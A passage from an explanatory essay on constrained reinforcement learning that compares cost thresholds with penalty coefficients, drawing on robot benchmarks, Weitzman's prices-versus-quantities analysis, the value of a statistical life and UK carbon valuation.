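Quadrupling the limit for the walking and running robots raised their reward by at most 7 per cent. On the other two tasks, tightening the limit reduced reward by about 62 per cent for the pushing robot and about 71 per cent for the button-pressing robot. Li and colleagues describe these losses as a collapse to near zero, which overstates them for this method, but they are severe.

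They conclude that limits should grow with the difficulty of the task, so that they are neither too loose nor too tight. This makes sense for a benchmark, because researchers can't tell which algorithm is better if all of them fail or all of them pass. But it would be an odd safety rule, because it would allow the most harm in the most dangerous tasks. A hospital, for example, would not accept more collisions between a robot and patients because a corridor is crowded. If the limit of 20 were a real requirement, the low rewards would be a correct and useful result, showing that robots can do very little of this work that safely with current methods.

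Xu and colleagues varied the limit within a single task, in which four robot hands play a piece while keeping their total power low. They tried limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, training each of two algorithms three times per limit. With CPO, the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, the two stricter limits led to lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones. With CUP, a newer algorithm, the loosest limit led to the least accurate playing. Loosening the limit cannot lower the best achievable reward, so the CUP result is probably due more to unreliable training, or to the gap between reward and accuracy, than to the limit. Neither algorithm reduced its average cost to 4.32.

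The largest of these limits is 33 times the smallest, and the experiment doesn't establish which is right. It shows how each limit affects the music, but not how much excess power a hand can take before it wears out. An engineer with the motor's data sheet might be able to answer that. The cost function also has its own limit, since it counts only power above a fixed maximum. Xu and colleagues say they chose such values for controlled evaluation.

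If a designer's arbitrary limit is somewhat too strict, it tends to lose more reward than a limit that is too loose by the same amount gains, though the looser limit also permits more harm. Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit by 10 lost much more reward than loosening it by 10 gained. This is expected when the frontier is concave. For the delivery robot, going from 4 collisions to 3 loses 5.4 deliveries, while going from 4 to 5 gains 4.7.

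### A limit that is really a tuning knob

Wagner and colleagues take the objection furthest. They accept positive thresholds for what they call soft constraints, such as wear and tear or a robot's battery charge, where a limited cost is tolerable, but they object to them for disasters. If any cost above zero means that a robot has injured someone or a car has crashed, they argue, there is "no meaningful notion" of an acceptable amount, and a positive limit encodes an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk.

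They also argue that a positive threshold confuses a specification, which describes what the designer wants, with a hyperparameter, which the designer adjusts until training works. Suppose a manager wants no collisions, sets the threshold to 0, and gets a robot that stays in its charging bay. The manager tries 2, then 5, then 10, and stops when the robot starts delivering. The final 10 reflects how much freedom this algorithm needed to learn this task, even though it may look like a statement about acceptable harm.

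According to Wagner and colleagues, learning can progress with around 17 violations on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a task in which a simple robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on tasks that involve driving in circles or obeying a speed limit. They add that the number needed also depends on the algorithm, the neural network and other settings. By these figures, the customary threshold of 25 allows more violations than learning requires on all the tasks, and over 25 times as many on the circle and speed-limit tasks.

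To show the effect of a looser limit, they trained four existing algorithms with limits of 0 and 15. They measured the share of episodes without a violation and the "safe reward", the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero. Two of the algorithms were CPO and RCPO, the method Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018.

| Task and algorithm | Episodes without violation, limit 0 | Episodes without violation, limit 15 | Safe reward, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 |
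|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle, CPO | 99% | 54% | 0.96 | 8.3 |
| Car Circle, RCPO | 90% | 61% | 10 | 9.4 |
| Point Push, CPO | 77% | 61% | −1.2 | 0.24 |
| Point Push, RCPO | 84% | 60% | −0.48 | 0.43 |
| Point Goal, CPO | 86% | 69% | −1.3 | 0.29 |
| Point Goal, RCPO | 85% | 71% | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| Swimmer Velocity, CPO | 99% | 0.1% | −3.8 | 0.00 |
| Swimmer Velocity, RCPO | 67% | 0% | 7.0 | 0.0 |

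Wagner and colleagues conclude that a looser limit can make agents much less safe without a matching gain in reward. The swimming robot's results support this, since almost none of its episodes were free of violations under the looser limit. The other tasks support it less clearly. In Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose more than eightfold, even though nearly half of its episodes counted as zero. In the pushing and goal tasks, both algorithms went from a negative reward, meaning the robot was useless, to a small positive one under the looser limit.

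The test's measures also favour its conclusion. An agent whose limit is 15 may do exactly what the designer asked, with an average cost of 15, and still fail every episode by a standard that allows no violations. The test therefore shows that a designer who wants no violations should not set the limit to 15, but not whether 15 is a bad limit for a designer who accepts an average cost of 15.

The complaint about tuning is still a good one, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether a threshold was chosen for safety or tuned to make training work. A threshold of 4 may come from a manager who decided that four bumps a shift are acceptable, or from an engineer who needed the training to converge. Some algorithms also search for a workable threshold automatically. The specification contains the same number in each case, and an inspector who reads it will probably take it for a decision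 about safety.

### Zero

Wagner and colleagues propose setting the threshold to zero. This removes most of the problems with units, because zero collisions also means zero contact steps, and zero per shift is also zero per hour or per year. Limiting the average to zero also guarantees that practically every shift is free of collisions, since a count of collisions can't be negative.

This works because the cost is zero when there is no harm and rises as harm increases. Li and colleagues also use a threshold of zero, but their system learns its cost function from people's judgements, and the cost can be negative. Zero there marks the border between what people labelled safe and unsafe. A designer can turn any threshold into zero by subtracting it from the cost, so a threshold of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a system tolerates no harm.

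A threshold of zero is often impossible to meet in practice. The delivery robot has no collisions only if it makes 20√0 = 0 deliveries. No finite penalty coefficient brings collisions to zero. A coefficient of 20 gives 0.25 collisions and 10 deliveries per shift, and a coefficient of 100 gives 0.01 collisions and 2 deliveries. Paternain and colleagues' proof that the frontier connects thresholds and coefficients does not cover this case, because it requires a policy that stays strictly below the threshold, and no policy can have fewer than zero collisions.

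The Lagrangian rule has a practical version of the same problem. When the threshold is zero, the cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier can only go up. Wagner and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. The agent remains unsafe if that value is too small and becomes permanently overcautious if it is too large.

Their own algorithm does better, but it doesn't reach zero cost on the harder tasks. When a simple robot had to travel to goals among many obstacles, 68 per cent of its episodes were free of violations and its average cost was 18. The most cautious of the rival methods reached 88 per cent, but its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on these tasks, and they recommend extra safeguards in deployment. A designer who set the threshold at 0 and got an average cost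 of 18 knows how far the agent fell short. But a manager deciding whether to deploy it still needs to know how much harm is too much, and a threshold of zero rules out every available agent.

The algorithm also reintroduces a number that someone must choose, β. Each update calculates how far one small change to the policy could reduce the cost, and requires at least a fraction β of that reduction. If the cost is 20 and one step could bring it down to 16, β = 0.75 requires a reduction of 3, to 17, and leaves the rest of the step free for improving the reward. In an idealised setting with finitely many situations, Wagner and colleagues prove that any β between 0 and 1 eventually leads to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. In practice, values from 0.6 to 0.9 produced agents with different trade-offs between reward and safety, which fell along a nearly straight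 line. So β controls the trade-off, and it is harder to explain to an outsider than a limit of 15 collisions. But β has no units, and 0.75 worked reasonably well on all seven tasks, which no single positive threshold is likely to do.

Apart from any algorithmic advantage, a threshold of zero also appeals to people because they like the idea of eliminating a risk altogether. But whoever lets a heavy robot move among people accepts some chance of an accident, even if the specified threshold is zero. If that chance is one injury in ten thousand shifts, a threshold of 0.0001 describes the accepted risk more accurately than 0. Wagner and colleagues would presumably answer that zero steers the algorithm in the right direction even if it never gets there, and they may well be right about training.

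Their argument also narrows the use of positive thresholds, as does that of Ramirez and colleagues, who reserve constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Positive thresholds still have a use, though, because some non-negotiable requirements allow a limited amount rather than zero. For example, a robot can use the charge its battery holds, but it will not get home if it needs more.

### Limits that come from outside

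A cost threshold can be arbitrary in a benchmark without being arbitrary in practice. Researchers comparing algorithms need a shared limit, but it matters little to them whether it is 20 or 30. Tomilin and colleagues note that real requirements vary a great deal, so their benchmark lets users change the limit. They contrast self-driving cars, which must cope with unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors, with nuclear reactor control, which they say tolerates no margin for error.

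As in other engineering work, the delivery company may be able to copy its limit from an existing rule. Its contract with the building's owner might allow at most one damaged door per thousand hours. Such a rule would usually also define what counts as damage, so the company would get the units from it as well as the number. The designer can then say where the limit came from, though it may still be unwise.

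Where no rule exists, the company could use human performance as a baseline. Suppose that human porters average 6 collisions and 80 deliveries per shift. A threshold of 6 then means that the robot may have no more collisions per shift than the average porter. With that threshold, the robot makes about 49 deliveries.

But the porters caused 6 collisions in 80 deliveries, about one for every 13, while the robot causes one for every 8. If the manager decides that the robot must be as careful per delivery as the porters, it may have only 2.25 collisions in a shift of 30 deliveries. Matching the porters' total of 6 would permit well over twice as many, though both limits come from the same records. The baseline also doesn't show whether 6 collisions were ever acceptable or whether people had merely got used to them.

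A manager can also base a coefficient on outside evidence. The company's files may show what an average collision costs in repairs and compensation, and what an average delivery earns. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a coefficient that the manager may find easier to defend than a threshold borrowed from the porters.

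## The case for penalties read as prices

A company that calculates its penalty from repair bills and delivery fees is treating the coefficient as a price. If the reward is measured in deliveries, a coefficient of 5 means that avoiding one collision is worth five deliveries, so the robot should accept another collision only if it gains more than five deliveries by doing so.

Reinforcement learning researchers often use the word "price", but usually for a number that an algorithm has found. For instance, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the Lagrange multiplier as the price of violating a constraint. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) includes a scenario closer to a price that someone supplies, in which a transport system's prices change daily. Planners who can't compute a new plan every day can prepare a set of policies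 that includes a best one for any price, then choose one once they know the latest prices. The argument that people should put a price on harm comes mostly from economics and government.

One argument for penalties is that a designer who sets a cap also sets a price implicitly, because any threshold that restricts the agent has a shadow price, whether or not the designer works it out. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) applies the same reasoning to public spending, arguing that every decision to go ahead with a project or drop it "involves assigning an implicit value to carbon". Stating the value openly helps keep decisions consistent.

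When the price of a collision differs between buildings, the robot makes fewer deliveries than it could for the same total number of collisions. Suppose the delivery company has a second building, where the robot can make 40√c deliveries with c collisions, twice as many as in the first. A threshold of 4 collisions in each building gives 40 + 80 = 120 deliveries and 8 collisions, but the shadow price is 5 deliveries per collision in the first building and 10 in the second. Applying a single price of about 7.9 to every collision would give 126.5 deliveries with the same 8 collisions, 1.6 in the first building and 6.4 in the second. People in the second building might reasonably object that they now get four times as many collisions as people in the first, whereas a uniform threshold sets the same limit for both.

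In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car might earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Someone who reads the fine as a price would say it was too low. If the fine covered all the harm from a collision, including injuries to other people, a car that still earned more by colliding would be creating more value than harm. The two camps disagree about whether such a car should still be taken off the road, as many people would want.

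### The value of a statistical life

Governments put a price on reducing the risk of death whenever they decide whether a safer road is worth the money. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. The department defines this value as the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. It adds that the name has often misled both the public and officials, because the figure is the value of reducing risk, not of life as such.

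Economists often estimate the figure from wages, by comparing jobs that are similar except for the danger. Suppose that each year, workers in the more dangerous job earn $1,420 more and one more in every 10,000 of them dies at work. Together, 10,000 workers then receive an extra $14.2 million for one additional death. Other economists ask people directly in surveys, which have their own errors. Each year the department adjusts its 2012 value of $9.1 million for inflation and rising incomes instead of making a new estimate.

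A designer can turn this figure into a penalty. Suppose a self-driving taxi has a one in ten million chance of killing someone on a trip if it drives gently, and three in ten million if it drives fast. Driving fast adds a risk of two in ten million, so at $14.2 million per death, it adds $2.84 to the penalty for the trip. If driving fast earns $2 more per trip, the taxi should drive gently, and if it earns $4 more, the taxi should drive fast. The designer can choose this penalty without knowing how the taxi's earnings depend on its safety.

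Training an agent on this price is harder. A penalty of $14.2 million per death would be right on average, but the gently driven taxi would cause only one death in ten million trips, so an agent learning by trial and error would almost never see the penalty. The designer would have to charge for something more frequent, such as near misses. If one near miss in 100,000 ends in a death, the price of a near miss is $142. That price depends on an estimate of how often near misses lead to deaths, which may be much less reliable than the official figure of $14.2 million.

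The official figures are disputed too. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its guidance on the value of a statistical life less than two years after publishing it. Its reasons included weaknesses in the evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to support the regulations it wanted. It still prices risk, but has returned to its earlier method, which it considers consistent with other agencies' methods.

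### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard economic analysis of when a price works better than a cap. In it, an authority wants to regulate one activity, such as air pollution, but doesn't know exactly what it will cost firms to clean up. It can order a set level of cleanliness, or announce a price and let the firms decide how much to clean. If the authority knew everything, it could get the same result either way.

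Weitzman thought most economists had at least a vague preference for prices, while most other people leaned towards regulating quantities directly. He offered no data for this, and attributed the second preference to unfamiliarity with economics. But he noted that private companies almost never allocate their own resources by setting internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it and gone back to ordinary planning. He argued that naming the right price is "neither easier nor harder" than naming the right quantity, because in principle both require the same information.

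By the "right" number, Weitzman meant the one that makes benefits minus costs as large as possible. For the delivery robot, the regulated quantity is the number of collisions it avoids. The benefit is the harm that doesn't happen, and the cost is the deliveries the robot gives up. The manager has to choose a number before training, and the agent finds out what safety costs only during training, much as Weitzman's firms discover their costs after the authority has announced its policy. His formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

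Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected gain from using the price instead of the quantity, so a negative Δ means the cap is expected to do better. The variance σ² measures how wrong the manager is likely to be about the marginal cost of safety, meaning the deliveries lost by avoiding one more collision. C″, which is positive, is the rate at which this marginal cost rises as the robot gets safer. B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. It is negative or zero because each further collision avoided does no more good than the one before.

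The formula comes from comparing the areas of two triangles. Suppose avoiding one more collision means losing a more deliveries than the manager expected. Under a cap, the robot still avoids as many collisions as planned. Under a price, it avoids a/C″ fewer, which brings the marginal cost back down to the price. The saving from allowing these extra collisions exceeds the price by a on the first and falls to the price itself on the last, so the total excess is the area of a triangle, a²/(2C″). But the extra collisions may do more harm than the price covers. If each is worse than the one before, the uncovered harm grows from zero to |B″|a/C″, and its total is the area of a second triangle, |B″|a²/(2C″²). Δ is the first area minus the second, averaged over possible errors.

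Around 4 collisions, the robot must give up 0.625 more deliveries to avoid each further collision than it did to avoid the last, so C″ = 0.625. Suppose the manager's estimate of the marginal cost is typically off by one delivery, so σ² = 1. If all collisions are equally bad, B″ = 0 and the price is better by 0.8 deliveries per shift. If each collision does 1.25 deliveries more harm than the one before, B″ = −1.25 and the cap is better by 0.8 deliveries per shift. The price and the cap do equally well at B″ = −0.625.

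The formula is exact only if both curves are quadratic near the chosen point, but in general a price does better when harm adds up evenly and a cap does better when harm gets worse quickly. Weitzman's example of harm that gets worse quickly is a river with just enough pollution to make it unfit for swimming.

This also qualifies his remark that both numbers need the same information. Each camp is describing a case in which its own number is easy to choose. If every collision does harm worth five deliveries, the right penalty is 5 whatever the frontier looks like, so the manager only needs to know about harm. A cap is easy to choose when four collisions are harmless and the fifth brings down a shelf, because 4 is then the right cap for almost any frontier.

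Two further results in Weitzman's paper matter more for safety than the formula itself. First, as harm becomes more sharply curved, or the marginal cost of safety becomes flatter, the disadvantage of a price grows without limit, whereas a cap can do that badly only under a narrow set of conditions. Weitzman concluded that planners who are unsure of the curves will often prefer caps, because caps avoid the worst errors. Second, the formula assumes that surprises about cost and benefit are unrelated, and the case for a cap gets stronger when both rise together. For example, if deliveries are most urgent when the corridors are most crowded, a price lets the robot collide more just when collisions do the most harm.

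Weitzman also assumed that the authority cannot revise its choice for some time. Picking the wrong kind of number matters less for a designer who can retrain the robot overnight in a simulator and inspect the result before using it.

### When the building or the business changes

In the original example, a coefficient of 5 and a threshold of 4 produce the same robot behavior. They produce different behavior when circumstances change and the manager doesn't update the coefficient or threshold. In both cases below, the company retrains the robot after the change.

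In the first case, a renovation narrows the corridors, and every way of driving now causes twice as many collisions. The frontier becomes 20√(c/2), with a slope of 10/√(2c), which equals 5 at 2 collisions. With the coefficient, the robot drives more carefully because each delivery would otherwise involve more collisions, and it has 2 collisions and makes 20 deliveries. With the threshold, it still has 4 collisions and makes 28.3 deliveries.

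In the second case, the company wins a contract for medical samples, and each delivery becomes worth twice as much. The robot's reward becomes 40√c, with a slope of 20/√c, which equals the coefficient of 5 at 16 collisions. With the coefficient, the robot therefore makes 80 deliveries and has four times as many collisions as before, while with the threshold both numbers stay the same.

In the table's net value, each collision subtracts 5 and each delivery adds 1, or 2 once deliveries are worth twice as much.

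| Change | Coefficient left at 5 | Threshold left at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries, net value 20 | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries, net value 20 |
| Every behaviour causes twice the collisions | 2 collisions, 20 deliveries, net value 10 | 4 collisions, 28.3 deliveries, net value 8.3 |
| Deliveries are worth twice as much | 16 collisions, 80 deliveries, net value 80 | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries, net value 60 |

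The price does better both times, but only because the calculation assumes that every collision does the same harm. Collisions after the fourth might each do four times as much, for example if staff start refusing to share the corridors with the robot. The 16 collisions in the last row would then do harm worth 260 against deliveries worth 160, a net loss of 100, while the cap would still yield a gain of 60.

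Even when the calculation favours the price, 16 collisions may be hard to defend, because the company and its customers gain from the medical contract while the people in the corridors get hit. A price adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them, unless the company actually pays the people it harms.

The second case also shows how much the price reading relies on knowing what the reward means. Doubling the reward has the same effect on training whatever the reason. But the coefficient should stay at 5 if deliveries have become more valuable and rise to 10 if a programmer has changed the scoring, so somebody has to remember why the reward doubled.

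### Rewards that are not money

Most training rewards have no such meaning. Designers often add bonuses for progress because an agent rewarded only at the end of a task learns slowly. These bonuses help the agent learn but have no value in themselves.

Movement bonuses can still distort a price. Suppose the delivery robot gets one point per delivery plus movement bonuses that add up to half a point per delivery. Its reward becomes 30√c, and a coefficient of 5 now leads to 9 collisions instead of 4. The manager thinks the robot treats a collision as equal to five lost deliveries, but the robot treats it as equal to 3.3. The manager could correct for this by raising the coefficient to 7.5, but only if they knew that the bonuses add up to half a point per delivery however the robot drives.

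Penalties in research papers are often meant as algorithm settings rather than prices. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) acknowledges that its penalty might need tuning for each environment to get good performance. Asking what one violation is worth would not help someone choose a number that is tuned until the agent performs well.

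Some industrial work does use penalties as real exchange rates, but there too an algorithm computes the rates. *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates* (2020) deals with control systems that have many physical limits. It penalises a forbidden action according to how far the action breaks each limit, weighted by that limit's shadow price. Engineers supply the limits, and the algorithm derives the shadow prices from them. These weights reflect how much each limit matters and even out differences in scale.

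These examples limit where people can use prices more than they count against the idea. With some effort, a taxi company or a warehouse can express its reward in money. It can also leave out the bonuses or choose ones that cancel out over the whole episode.

### A price sets no upper limit

A robot with a penalty coefficient of 5 may have 2 collisions or 16, depending on the building and the business. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that an agent trained on a single combined reward will meet each separate requirement. Weitzman makes the same point with a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would get flights from whoever can provide them most cheaply, but it might get too few, and the rescue would then fail.

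A related result limits which preferences a price can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a single reward can reproduce a preference over several quantities only if the preference amounts to adding them up with fixed weights. This excludes preferences with a threshold, such as the paper's example of a designer who wants one quantity to reach a minimum level and, among policies that achieve this, prefers those that do best on a second quantity.

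This is consistent with the earlier finding that each threshold on a concave frontier has a matching coefficient. A coefficient of 5 and a threshold of 4 have the same best policy in the original building, but they rank the other policies differently. With the coefficient, a policy with 1 collision and 20 deliveries scores 15 points, and so does one with 9 collisions and 60 deliveries. A manager with a firm limit of 4 collisions would accept the first policy and reject the second. The difference matters because training rarely finds the best policy, so the designer has to choose among imperfect ones.

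Defenders of prices can reply that a guarantee of at most 4 collisions has no special value if the fifth is no worse than the fourth. This is a fair answer for bumps and scratches, but it is less convincing when a company has promised someone else a limit, because the promise has value to the people who rely on it even if 4 was an arbitrary choice.

### The price of carbon

To price a harm, people must also agree on what it is worth, and the British government's experience with carbon emissions suggests that this can be harder than agreeing on a target. Officials use a value per tonne of carbon dioxide to judge whether policies are worth their cost. Until 2009 they based this value on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that one more tonne does over its lifetime in the atmosphere. The value for 2007 was £25.50 per tonne.

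The Department of Energy and Climate Change cited damage estimates ranging from zero to over £1,000 per tonne of carbon, or about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimates depended on how fast damage grows with temperature, how much weight to give to future generations, and possible catastrophes that nobody knew how to value. But Britain had a legal target of cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. The department started from that target, estimated the cost of the last and most expensive tonne of cuts needed to meet it, and used that cost as the value of carbon. In reinforcement learning terms, it stopped choosing the coefficient directly and instead set a threshold and worked out the multiplier.

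The 2020 values were at first £25 per tonne in industries covered by the European Union's emissions trading scheme and £60 in the rest of the economy, because each had its own target. The department acknowledged that a single price would be more efficient, but separate targets implied separate prices, as they did for the two buildings.

Parliament tightened the 2050 target to net zero in 2019. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) then raised the value for 2020 from £60 to £241, a fourfold increase before inflation, and stopped using separate values for the two parts of the economy. The increase did not reflect a finding that a tonne of carbon dioxide does four times as much damage. The review considered returning to damage estimates but again rejected them because it judged them too dependent on uncertain assumptions. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon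 valuation* (2025) puts the current value at £273 per tonne for 2025, in 2022 prices, with a range of 50 per cent either way.

The damage estimates have not converged since. The Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) cites a recent review in which the social cost of carbon in 2050 ranges from £72 to £945 per tonne, a factor of 13. The value based on the target is £409 for that year, and the range of plus or minus 50 per cent around it spans a factor of three. The committee adds that people still disagree about which approach is more useful.

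The Oxford economist Helm (2009), an early critic of the new method, wrote in *Peer Review* that a value derived from a target is right for finding the cheapest way to meet the target, but that officials still need an estimate of the damage to judge whether the target is a good one. If the damage from a tonne of emissions is much smaller than the cost of avoiding it, the target is badly set. Helm also thought that the costs of cutting emissions were too uncertain for single numbers to be of much use.

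The delivery company can run the same check. Its threshold of 4 collisions implies a price of 5 deliveries per collision. If its records show that a collision does only as much harm as losing 2.5 deliveries, the threshold is too strict, and 16 would be better. A manager would need to work out the shadow price to notice this.

The carbon case is limited evidence about people in general, because climate damage spreads over centuries and the whole world, which makes it about as hard to price as any harm could be. Transport officials, by contrast, have agreed on a value for preventing a death and have kept the same method since 2013. Setting the carbon target also took judgement. The committee that recommended it had to decide how much risk was tolerable, and aimed to keep warming close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C below 1 per cent. Still, politicians could settle on that target and write it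 into law while estimates of the damage were far apart, as supporters of thresholds would have predicted.

### When a coefficient works as a price

A coefficient works as a price if the designer can say what one violation costs without first knowing the frontier, and if the reward is in the same unit as that cost. The harm also has to be roughly proportional to the number of violations over the whole range the agent might reach. The frontier needs to be concave, since otherwise, as Weitzman notes, there may be no price that leads to certain outcomes. Damage to doors and parcels in a warehouse probably meets all of these conditions. Injuries to people may meet them in theory, but the people who might be hurt also have to accept that the robot will take more risks whenever its work becomes more valuable.

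A manager can test this with the medical contract. If 16 collisions seem right when deliveries are worth twice as much, the manager thinks of collisions as having a price. If 4 still seems like the most anyone should put up with, the manager has a limit in mind, and a coefficient of 5 would misrepresent it.

Many managers would probably answer somewhere in between, and a designer can express that too. In the method of Ding and colleagues, the designer states a preferred limit, which may be impossible to meet, and a price for relaxing it that rises as the limit gets looser. Training then adjusts the limit and the policy together until the price of relaxing the limit slightly more equals the reward gained by doing so. Suppose the delivery company starts from a limit of zero and sets the price at 1.25 deliveries times the number of collisions already allowed. In the original building, the robot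 ends up with 4 collisions, where the price has reached 5. If every behaviour causes twice the collisions, it ends up with about 3.2, and if deliveries become twice as valuable, with about 6.3. In the last two cases, the fixed price gave 2 and 16, and the cap gave 4 in both.

The company now has to choose a starting limit and a rate of increase instead of a single number. Weitzman knew that such schedules could do better than either a plain price or a plain cap. He left them out of his comparison because more complicated instructions have their own drawbacks and the two simple ones are easy to understand.

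## Can a coefficient be chosen to produce a wanted level of violations?

Ray and colleagues object to penalties mainly because a designer cannot predict what a coefficient will do. Other researchers have tested this by training the same system with different coefficients and counting how often the trained system met the requirements.

These counts measure how much work it takes to search for a coefficient. None of the researchers asked people to predict a coefficient's effect before training, so the experiments don't show how well an experienced engineer would guess or whether people understand coefficients.

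### Searching for a single coefficient

Finding a coefficient is easiest when there is only one requirement. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an experiment from a 2022 paper that two of them had co-written. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits using at most 50 per cent of its connections, and penalised the share of connections in use. They first tried a very small coefficient and a fairly large one, then repeatedly tried the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of the range that still contained the coefficient they needed.

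| Training run | Coefficient | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They stopped after seven runs because the last network was within one percentage point of the target. Each run took about eight minutes, so the search took nearly an hour. A Lagrangian run took less than 2 per cent longer than one with a fixed coefficient, and, according to the 2022 work, one such run is enough.

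If the requirement really is "at most 50 per cent", a designer could have stopped after the second run, which already met it. The seventh run, which Ramirez and colleagues accepted, was half a percentage point over. They say that using too few connections reduces performance, but accuracy on the training images was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven runs. The smaller network from the second run might still have done worse on new images.

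Their other experiment was harder on coefficients. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half of them in each of two classes, and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. The classifier had to become less accurate to do this. They tried 20 coefficients, namely zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100. The results changed abruptly in the middle of the range:

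| Coefficient | Average probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 51.1% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |

None of the 20 penalty coefficients came within a percentage point of the 70 per cent target. Ramirez and colleagues then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrangian method. Fifteen hit the target, all with an accuracy of 84.25 per cent. The five smallest missed it because the multiplier grew too slowly or, at a step size of zero, did not grow.

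In a footnote, Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a coefficient between 1 and 2.15 that works. It probably would, since the multiplier settled at 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs. But if the probability rises evenly between 1 and 2.15, only coefficients in a band about 0.11 wide land within one point of the target. By contrast, the step sizes that worked ranged from 0.00215 to 100, a factor of more than 46,000.

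When there is only one requirement, tuning a coefficient is a nuisance, but a few more runs are usually enough to get it right. After each run with a larger penalty, the designer can tell whether to raise or lower the coefficient next.

### Several requirements at once

With several requirements, the search gets much longer. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* at the video game company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. Their character had to reach a goal in an arena. It also had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time.

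Roy and colleagues gave each requirement its own penalty and tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination of weights, they trained a new character for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

With only the marker requirement, all seven characters complied, and many also reached the goal reliably. When the lava requirement was added, only 2 of the 49 characters complied and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 characters did both.

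Part of this drop comes from the requirements themselves. The lava gets in the way of walking to a goal, while looking at a marker hardly does, so the two-requirement search would have been harder even with a single weight to set. Even with a count of zero, some characters may have met all the requirements but been useless at the task. A good combination may also lie between the weights that Roy and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help.

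But the number of runs does grow with each added requirement, and a fourth would bring it to 2,401 at the same spacing. The designer also can't simply tune one weight at a time, because the weights can affect each other. For example, a character that takes a long way round the lava may use more energy, so after raising the lava penalty, the designer could find that the old energy penalty is no longer large enough. A designer who uses thresholds still has to write one number for each requirement, but the algorithm can adjust all the multipliers in the same run.

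### Reusing a coefficient

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* tested whether a good coefficient still works when the target changes, using a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur. The robot was rewarded for speed and penalized for the power its motors used, and it had to meet a minimum speed. The researchers trained it with four fixed coefficients and compared the results with those of a Lagrangian method.

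At first they rewarded all speed equally, and none of the four coefficients produced a moderate speed. With the largest, the robot stood still. With the other three, it ran at about 1.25 metres per second, fast enough to reach the end of the course before time was up.

They then stopped rewarding speed above the target, which made the fixed coefficients work much better. The table shows the robot's average speed in metres per second. Each figure comes from four training runs.

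| Target speed | Coefficient 0.003 | Coefficient 0.001 | Coefficient 0.0003 | Coefficient 0.0001 | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

With the best fixed coefficient, 0.001, the robot came close to the lower target speeds. At a target of 0.1 metres per second, it used less power than with the Lagrangian method, 104 watts against 127, but was slightly too slow. At a target of 0.5, it used 251 watts, against 143 with the Lagrangian method. The researchers also trained robots that could switch between target speeds on command. For these, 0.001 worked well at low speeds but left the robot 0.1 metres per second too slow at a target of 0.5, where 0.0003 was better. The right coefficient therefore changed with the target, even though the robot and the task stayed the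 same.

The robots may have stood still more because training failed than because the coefficient was too high. By the reported averages, standing still used about 55 watts, which at a coefficient of 0.003 gives a score of −0.16. Walking at 0.55 metres per second for 143 watts would have given 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12. If the penalty applied to power in watts, as the reported units suggest, walking would have scored higher than standing still, but the robots never learned to walk. A designer who saw them standing still would naturally conclude that the coefficient was too high for them to walk at all.

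Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tried to reuse coefficients across robots. They trained five simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 0.4, where 1 is the maximum, and tested eight coefficients from 0.00001 to 100. No coefficient suited all five robots. Coefficients of 0.1 or less tended to give more reward and more torque than larger ones. With some large coefficients, the torque fell early in training and then rose again.

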